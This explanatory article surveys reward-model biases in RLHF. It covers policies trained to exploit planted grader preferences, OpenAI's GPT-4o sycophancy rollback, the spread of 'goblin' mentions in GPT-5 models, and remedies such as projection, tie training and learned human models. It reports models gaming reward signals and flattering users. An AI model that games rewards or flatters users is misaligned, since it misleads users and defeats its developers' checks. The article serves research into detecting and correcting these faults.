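The policy learned to exploit six of the eight preferences. It generally did so sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers, probably because rewarding good answers also makes their other features more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so training initially discouraged it. With only six cases, the pattern is suggestive, but it also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

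The researchers think training missed the other two because blessings are rare in replies to instructions and the rewarded layout is rare in health answers. The layout was also harder to produce, which slowed its exploitation. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. After training found the layout bonus, use of the layout spread unusually slowly.

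Self-praise did the most damage. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Such harm might not show up on a general benchmark. The model that learned to praise itself while following instructions scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above its 10.3 before training, although its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

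A bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is large and unusually easy to detect, so weaker biases in real graders may take longer to exploit. The two preferences that training missed might also have emerged with more steps or a more capable policy. A short trial run can therefore confirm that a policy will exploit a bias, but not that it won't.

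## Two cases from ChatGPT

Anyone can audit an open reward model such as Skywork's, but companies rarely release the ones behind their commercial chatbots. When a chatbot develops a bad habit, usually only its developer can look for the cause in its training. OpenAI has published its findings on two such habits in ChatGPT, flattering users and mentioning goblins.

A company's account can show that a fault reached a real product and what its staff found when they investigated. Because the company chooses which incidents to explain, its account can't show how often rewards cause such faults. Outsiders also can't rerun the training to check the diagnosis.

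### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. Engineers fine-tuned the model on examples of ideal answers, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The resulting behaviour depends on which signals the engineers include and how much weight each one gets.

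The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user jokingly pitched a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

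### What the tests showed before release

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. These users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four of the more than 40 current and former employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

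Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

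The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it also counted thumbs up and thumbs down, along with direct comparisons and patterns of use. If people give flattery a thumbs up, learning to flatter will improve a model's results on such a test, even though flattery is a fault.

### Why a thumbs up was misleading

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose it scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

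(1 − w) × 1 − w × 1.5 = 1 − 2.5w

With 30% of the weight on thumbs ratings, the candid answer is still 0.25 points ahead. At 50%, it is 0.25 points behind, and training favours flattery. Several changes could each look harmless alone because they only shrink the candid answer's lead, but together reverse the ranking.

The thumbs signal is an example of misread feedback, because training treated immediate approval as evidence that an answer was good for the user. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI had also not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where the consequences may take a long time to appear. Similarly, the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study rated a misleading chatbot well until they learned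 what they had bought.

In its first explanation, OpenAI said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Daily return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs up, and the flattering version did better on them too.

It is also hard to say what users as a whole wanted. A vocal group complained about the update, while the people in the A/B test had liked it. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

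### How much the thumbs signal explains

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have separated its effect from those of the other changes.

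The new signal was probably not the only cause, because the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI kept the restored version, from late March, because it did not want to lose recent gains in maths, science and coding.

After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also added a reward signal to training that scored answers for sycophancy, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

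OpenAI does not state whether the same grader produced the training scores and the test results. If the same grader produced both, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader scored as sycophancy. The complaints about GPT-5's coldness suggest that its manner did change, though they don't show that it became more honest.

OpenAI also argued in April 2025 that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and planned to offer several to choose from. Training for one of those personalities caused the second fault.

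### Goblins in GPT-5.1 and later models

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI looked for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and the company did not find them especially alarming.

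The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated in one setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses contained the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The Nerdy system prompt explains some of this, because it told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the words had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2%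 of the datasets.

A signal unrelated to these words would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21. Even with only 21 independent datasets, such a signal would favour the words in at least 76.2% of them only about 1% of the time.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the bias tests on open reward models, which change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. The signal may have favoured the words themselves or a style that they accompanied, and training would make goblins more common in either case.

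### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but found that use of the words grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt during training. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers that mentioned a goblin rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other answers that did might rise from 0.05% to 0.2%. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so training it under one prompt can change what it writes under another.

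Reused training data then strengthened the habit. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. The Nerdy reward made goblins more common in those answers, and therefore in the examples. A model that imitates the examples will mention goblins more often even before it is rewarded for it, so further reinforcement learning can reward more of these mentions.

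OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

The case prompted an outside experiment on when such habits spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in an average of 50.5% under the others. But when a model was trained under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds much closer to the Nerdy one, the gap between the training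 prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit mostly stayed under that prompt.

Earlier training can reduce this separation. The researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the goblin training with one. Across three such prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is not very surprising, since the first stage had already taught the habit without a system prompt. The more informative result is that goblin training also helped a different habit spread. When the second stage taught sycophancy instead, the gap for sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

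Zhao and colleagues propose that each model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, and that habits spread when training changes this persona. ChatGPT's models go through many stages of training, which may have made the Nerdy habit more likely to spread than in a fresh model. The experiment can't confirm this, because its models were much smaller and learned by imitating examples full of goblins rather than from a reward.

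### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. When employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

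The evidence for the cause is stronger here than in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI compared the scores directly, followed the words through training and found them in the data for a later model. But it does not report training a model with only the Nerdy signal removed, so it is unknown how much of the increase that signal caused. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring how much different training pressures contribute to a change like this.

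### Where the preference came from

Before OpenAI explained the goblins, outsiders could confirm the increase in goblin mentions but only guess at its cause. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, which had found the increase in its own traffic. The post's author spent about an hour trying to elicit goblins with short prompts and got few. Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The author took the results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, but such short questions gave the model little occasion to use the metaphors in which the habit appeared.

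The same post quotes a guess by the blogger Scott Alexander that a couple of human raters had been "really into" goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. OpenAI's later explanation confirmed only part of this guess, although a commenter declared him right. OpenAI found a reward signal that favoured goblins, but it does not say whether that signal was learned from human ratings.

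Human raters may have liked the occasional mention of a goblin, or they may have chosen playful answers that happened to include one. Alternatively, a language model may have graded answers against a description of the Nerdy personality, in which case the preference could have come from the grader's own training. The case is good evidence that a reward can favour an accidental feature and spread it through a product, but it does not show that anyone misread human feedback.

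## Trials of methods against confounders

OpenAI stopped rewarding goblins by deleting an entire reward signal. It could do this because it was also retiring the personality that the signal served. Developers usually need to keep a reward model that overrates length or confidence, because the same model also rewards accuracy and clarity. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove a confounder and leave the rest of the reward intact. Whether a remedy works is also evidence about why the reward model relied on the confounder.

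### Removing a direction from the reward model

A language reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last layer turns these into a score. Fein and colleagues, whose audit found biases in five reward models, looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to each bias. For length, they took a concise and a wordy version of correct solutions to the same maths problems, and subtracted the average activations of the concise versions from those of the wordy ones. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction p. They then removed the part of every answer's activations h that lies along it:

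new h = h − (p·h)p

The score can then no longer depend on that direction, and the reward model does not need retraining. For hedging, they compared the same answers with and without the stock phrase from their audit.

The length correction worked on models with opposite biases. In the older OpenAssistant model, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer models, the correction reduced the penalty for long maths solutions without lowering accuracy on short ones.

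More surprisingly, removing the hedging direction made the reward models prefer direct wording on questions where they could identify the correct answer and hedged wording where they could not. The activations apparently contained some information about which answers were reliable, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and tested whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it got right. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model kept its correlation only when they removed just half of the component along each direction.

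The method significantly reduced position bias in three of the five models. With the length, hedging and position corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues used a statistical test to check that the loss was below 5 points, a loose standard given that 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. They also had the length-corrected models choose the best of 64 answers to each question. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and answers to general requests improved for four of the five models. For the general requests, they had to build a new direction from similar requests.

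Fein and colleagues could not reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with users' wrong suggestions, without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other loss. A hedging phrase can change while the answer stays the same, but whether agreement is good depends on whether the user is right, so subtracting one direction cannot separate good agreement from bad. The researchers put the preference for particular language models' writing styles in the same group as sycophancy, because style is entangled with content.

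### A length penalty with side effects

A simpler way to discourage long answers is to deduct points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else this changes. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork's Llama-based reward model and the score

reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

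| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes.

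Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for this shift of pressure from exploiting one confounder to exploiting another. At λ = 8, the length penalty deducts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge. The reward model already scored hedged answers lower, so the penalty added to the pressure on the policy to drop hedges.

That explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the 15-point fall in accuracy. The policy may also have cut reasoning or detail that helped it answer correctly, in which case shortening the answers lowered accuracy directly, not through a shift to another confounder. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it used only one reward model and one small policy.

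Length may be linked to sycophancy too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the policy trained with one showed no significant change in it.

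### Why test scores cannot show where a bias went

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on such a set can show whether a bias has disappeared or just moved, even if the set includes the true quality of every answer.

If a developer removes a reward model's weight on length before training a policy, the policy's other qualities change too, depending on how they correlate with length in the starting policy's answers. Suppose the weight was 1, all features follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has strength τ = 1. Removing the weight then changes the average of any other feature by the negative of its correlation with length.

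| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Bias removed |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | Worse answers and a new bias |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Each of the four rows describes a different starting policy. All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are the same. In their proof, Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting policies in a similar way.

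They also proved that developers can tell these outcomes apart by comparing the answers of policies trained with and without the correction. This is almost true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by how those answers change. Developers still need a way to measure true quality, and a bias could move to a feature that nobody tracks.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to pick the best of many answers, or to train a policy briefly, with at least two starting policies. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. They should also report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores, which affects policy training but not rankings.

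None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to show that a method had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. In five, the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better policies but did not track other features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure true quality. Many of these methods may still work well.

One of the five methods fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it again, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 on general requests. But that correlation was calculated across answers to different requests, while a policy learns from comparing answers to the same request. In those comparisons, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was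 stronger than their earlier preference for either shorter or longer answers. On maths problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate. Fein and colleagues' projection did better in the same tests, but it also made answers worse for one of the five reward models.

### Training on ties

A developer can also change the comparisons a reward model learns from without changing the model's design. Moya and colleagues, whose theorem describes how spurious features gain weight, proposed adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways. They would label the winner of each tie at random, with equal odds for each answer.

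Training on random labels pushes the scores of the two answers together. Suppose two answers are equally good and the reward model scores the longer one 2 points higher. Under Bradley-Terry, it predicts that the longer answer will win 88% of the time. The training gradient widens the gap with a strength of 0.12 when the label favors the longer answer, and narrows it with a strength of 0.88 when the label favors the shorter one. With random labels, the average gradient narrows the gap with a strength of 0.38, and it reaches zero only when the scores are equal. Because the answers are equally good, training closes the gap mainly by reducing the weight on length.

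Ties also help in the earlier example where quality is hard to measure. Suppose ties make up 30% of the training pairs, and the average squared difference in length is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs. Under the same equations, the reward model's weight on length falls from 0.59 to 0.16, and its weight on measured quality rises from 0.26 to 0.36. If the link between length and quality reverses, the reward model picks the better answer 68% of the time instead of 36%. On data like the original, its accuracy falls from 83% to 79%, because length was a useful clue there.

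Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on their hotel task and found no such drawback when they added ties, which were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value. Ties made up 30% of the pairs. In informative ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size, and the other had the worst. In uninformative ties, those attributes still followed the small difference in value.

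| Training data | Original correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so extra data alone cannot explain the 10-point difference between them in the last column. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11 points when 10% of the pairs were ties.

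The model probably did not learn to ignore the irrelevant attributes completely. If it had, it should have done about equally well on all three tests, assuming the pairs were equally hard. It is unclear why the model did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation.

In Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment, accuracy on reversed data stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary comparison pairs. It rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the pairs.

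*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance in translation and summarisation. Replacing Bradley-Terry with models of human preference that give ties a probability of their own avoided the drop. These results concern ordinary performance, where a confounder may still be a useful clue, so they do not contradict the gains on reversed data. But they suggest that developers should not expect ties to leave performance intact on every task, as they did in the hotel result.

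### Good answers and answers that look good

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) presented the method on a forum in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. A reader objected that weakening the correlation in the data seemed "somewhat like cheating". If developers could supply data without the confounder, there would be no problem to solve.

The authors replied that ties are an especially easy way to change the data, because developers don't have to name the confounder. If annotators mark two answers as equally good, labeling that pair at random reduces the reward model's weight on every irrelevant feature in which the answers differ. The authors believe some companies already let annotators declare ties but then discard those pairs.

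Developers can instead collect pairs in which the better answer has less of the confounder, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Each of these pairs gives the model more information than a tie, but developers must know which confounder to target. They can also overcorrect and give the confounder a negative weight, as may have happened with the newer reward models that penalise long solutions. Ties stop pushing the weight down once it reaches zero.

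The reader then raised a harder case. Suppose judges label the training data after a quick look, and their impression of an answer has a correlation of 0.8 with its actual quality. A slower check might raise the correlation to 0.95 but still miss many of the same errors. Developers can then collect only ties that look equal after the slower check. The researchers agreed that ties cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available, and can only reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance but not after careful checking.

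Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong answers after three minutes. If such evaluators judge a persuasive wrong answer and a plain correct one equally good, labelling the pair at random teaches the reward model to be indifferent between them. This is better than teaching it to prefer the wrong answer, but it also reduces the weight on correctness.

### Finding and choosing ties

Existing preference data may already contain many ties mislabeled as a win for one answer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) studied a method for improving a model's factual recall that always marks a reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's own answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO therefore taught the model to avoid many correct answers because of their phrasing.

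Yamamoto and Kawahara had another language model identify these pairs and then reversed their labels. If a share p of the pairs contains a real factual error, each reversed pair gets the weight p / (1 − p). With p = 1/3, the weight is 1/2, and the total push towards the reference style is

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0

This method improved accuracy on questions about the training documents, while ordinary DPO with the same reference answers did not. The style difference between the two sets of answers cancels exactly only at the start of training, and only if it is the same size in every pair. That is plausible when one template produced all the preferred answers and one model produced all the rejected ones, but not for ordinary human comparisons.

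When ties are plentiful, developers can save computation by training on the most useful ones. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each tie would reduce a model's total reliance on spurious features. The effect depends on how differently the model currently scores the two answers. A gap of 2 points produces the average force of 0.38 calculated above, while a gap of 0.1 produces only 0.025. The effect also depends on how the other weights readjust, and some ties increase the total reliance.

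The full calculation takes a lot of compute and requires a way to measure the reliance. A simpler rule, which takes less compute, chooses the ties with the largest score gaps. It worked about as well in most of the experiments, and better in one. On a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, the safer of two answers was always right, but in training it usually also contained more emojis. With the emoji pattern reversed, 500 chosen ties gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for random ones.

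The researchers made these ties by replacing a hotel's irrelevant attributes or deleting emojis, so they knew that quality had not changed. Choosing the ties with the largest gaps in reward score could be risky when people label the ties. If an annotator mistakenly calls a good and a bad answer equal, a good reward model will score them very differently, and the rule will select that pair. The experiments did not test this risk.

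### Asking for reasons

A comparison records which behaviour a person preferred but not why. Hwang and colleagues supplemented the comparisons in their cube tasks with a short phrase giving the reason. In these tasks, the ordinary method could not determine whether size or colour mattered.

Their method also uses a direction, but for the opposite purpose. A language model that the researchers did not train further converts the reason, "the cube is larger", into a list of numbers, which defines a direction. The reward model splits its description of each behaviour into a part along that direction and a remainder, and both contribute to the score. Training requires the part along that direction to explain the choice. The stricter version also requires the remainder to score equally for both behaviours, so that colour cannot decide the comparison through the remainder. With numerical inputs,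 removing this second requirement reduced average accuracy on swapped colours from 88% to 75%.

The benefit was largest when the robot used camera images. The table shows accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours.

| Task | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Pushing | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Placing | 46% | 83% | 100% |
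| Pulling | 5% | 59% | 98% |

The middle column shows that reasons account for only part of the improvement. The larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two, so training on all four already weakened the link between size and colour.

The reasons probably also depend on this variation. An untrained image network cannot determine from the phrase "the cube is larger" which pixels show size. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could have fitted every comparison by learning to represent redness along the "larger" direction. The same phrase described red cubes in some tasks and blue cubes in others, so only size fitted every comparison.

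Raters may not need to explain every choice. In a version with two tasks and numerical inputs, accuracy on picking up the right cube after the swap was 82% with reasons for every comparison, 78% with reasons for only a quarter, and 60% without reasons. Using 16 wordings of the reason raised accuracy to 87%, so the method does not depend on one fixed phrase. But reasons did not help on the pulling task with numerical inputs, where the strict version scored 86%, compared with 91% for training on the same four tasks without reasons.

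Hwang and colleagues also tested more varied reasons. In two robot-arm tasks, the background colour predicted which behaviour was better, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The ordinary method scored 23% and 11%, while a looser version of their method scored 79% and 90%. The looser version suits comparisons where several things differ at once and the reason covers only one, because it lets the rest differ as long as the reason explains more of the choice.

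A program that knew the true reward wrote all of these reasons, so they were all correct. People are less reliable. Some of Wu's participants praised answers they had rejected, and their explanations may have had little to do with their choices. If a rater prefers an answer because it sounds confident but says it is accurate, the method would teach the reward model to treat confidence as accuracy. All the experiments also took place in simulation.

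### What developers must know in advance

The methods differ most in what developers have to know before they can use them.

| Method | What developers must know |
|---|---|
| Length penalty | What the confounder is and how to measure it |
| Projection | What the confounder is, with examples that differ in little else |
| Ties | Which answers are equally good |
| Reversed labels | Which losing answers are correct, and that style differs in the same way across pairs |
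| Reasons | Why the rater chose, with data in which the confounder varies |

An automated search found that a Skywork reward model gave higher scores to political answers with three spaces between words, which nobody would have thought to penalise beforehand. Once this is known, a developer can make pairs of answers that differ only in spacing, then either remove the corresponding direction or train on the pairs as ties. Ties collected from ordinary answers would probably not help, because hardly any of those answers contain triple spaces. Ties can therefore correct unnamed confounders only if those features already vary in the data, and a policy in training may find others.

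## Trials of methods against misread feedback

Ties and projections change how much weight a reward model gives each feature, but they treat people's judgements as accurate. Neither method would help if users approved of a reservation because they never learned about the break-in behind it. Designers can give people more information before they judge, as in hindsight feedback, or change the human model used to turn judgements into a reward. Researchers have mostly tested new human models on robots and simulated people.

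### Learning how people choose

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late, probably because people underestimate how long tasks take. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, the lateness can only be a random error or something the student wanted. If designers assume instead that the student overvalues short-term pleasure, they may infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and an assistant might delete the draft so the student can write it again.

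In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases from data. Their network takes a map and a reward, and predicts how a person would move. They first trained it on maps where they knew the reward. To infer the reward on a new map, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predicted moves matched the person's.

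Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's goals and biases can't both be inferred from behavior without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way on similar maps, and that designers know what the person wanted on some of them. A second version of their method replaces the known rewards with the assumption that the person is nearly optimal. It starts from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, and without that training it earned less than 3% of the available reward.

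They simulated 12 demonstrators: an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each. The table gives the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Learned human model | Network that assumes Boltzmann | Exact planner that assumes optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 98% |
| Overconfident | 82% | 71% | 98% |
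| Optimal, with noise | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Tempted by nearby rewards, with noise | 99% | 77% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The learned model did better on average than a network of the same kind that assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour. But a neural network only approximates planning, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. An exact planner did better than the learned model on all six of those, including the five whose biases it did not account for, but it usually failed when the demonstrator was noisy. They did not report results for an exact planner that accounted for noise, which would have been a fairer comparison.

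The method also needed 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. Real people probably have different biases in different tasks, so what a network learned from someone's driving might not apply to their cooking.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much designers could gain if they had the right human model. They found that irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour, though they had expected it to be harder to learn from.

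One of their simulations shows why. A driver who plans well merges between two cars whether or not she likes to go fast, so watching her reveals nothing about her preferred speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed swerves off the road to overtake, while one who doesn't care about speed merges normally. There were four possible preferences, so a robot that guessed would give the true one a 25% probability. The robot typically still gave it 25% after watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but 50% after watching one who planned only three steps ahead.

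Random mistakes can be informative too. Someone who never errs picks A over B whether A is better by 1 point or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the frequency of mistakes indicates how strongly the person prefers A. Chan and colleagues simulated eight biases in small random environments. Seven of them, at some strength, made the reward easier to infer, provided that the robot had a correct model of the bias and its strength.

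When the robot wrongly assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored them. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. Robots that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than robots that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount rate can ruin the inferred reward, but their proof relies on enormous bonuses, which were not among the 64 possible rewards in the random environments. A neural network reward model can represent such bonuses, so the robots' results may not carry over.

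### Learning less from feedback the robot can't explain

A robot can also check whether its model of a person fits what that person just did. Bobu and colleagues do this with β, a parameter that normally describes how reliably a person picks better options. They re-estimate β each time the person pushes the robot's arm, and treat a low value as a sign that the robot's model lacks the feature the person cares about.

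The estimate compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (size of push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions a push has, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose k is 2, λ is 1 and the robot's only feature is the height of the cup it carries. Someone pushes down with a force of 3 and drifts sideways with a force of 0.5, so the squared size of the push is 9.25. A push of 3 straight down would have lowered the cup just as far, with a squared size of 9. The difference is 0.25, which makes β 4.

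Suppose someone instead pushes sideways with a force of 3 and down with a force of 0.5. The squared size of the push is still 9.25, but a push of 0.5 straight down, with a squared size of 0.25, would have changed the height just as much. The difference is 9, so β is only 0.11. This push was a very inefficient way to change the height, so the person probably wanted something else.

The robot then compares β with values from earlier pushes, for which the researchers knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. From this it estimates the probability that its features explain the new push, and it scales its learning roughly in proportion to that probability. If the ordinary rule would change the weight on height by 0.5, the robot changes it by about 0.45 when the probability is 90% and 0.05 when it is 10%.

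In recorded pushes, β was higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). The version that estimates β did better in the study where 12 people taught a robot that sometimes lacked a feature, but it could not teach the robot to hold the cup upright, because the robot had no way to represent the cup's angle. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask when β is low.

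The check works less well when the robot has more features, because some combination of them will fit almost any push. It also catches only feedback that the features explain poorly. If raters consistently prefer convincing answers, a reward for sounding convincing explains their choices well, so β would be high and the check would not flag a problem.

### Fitting β to each form of feedback

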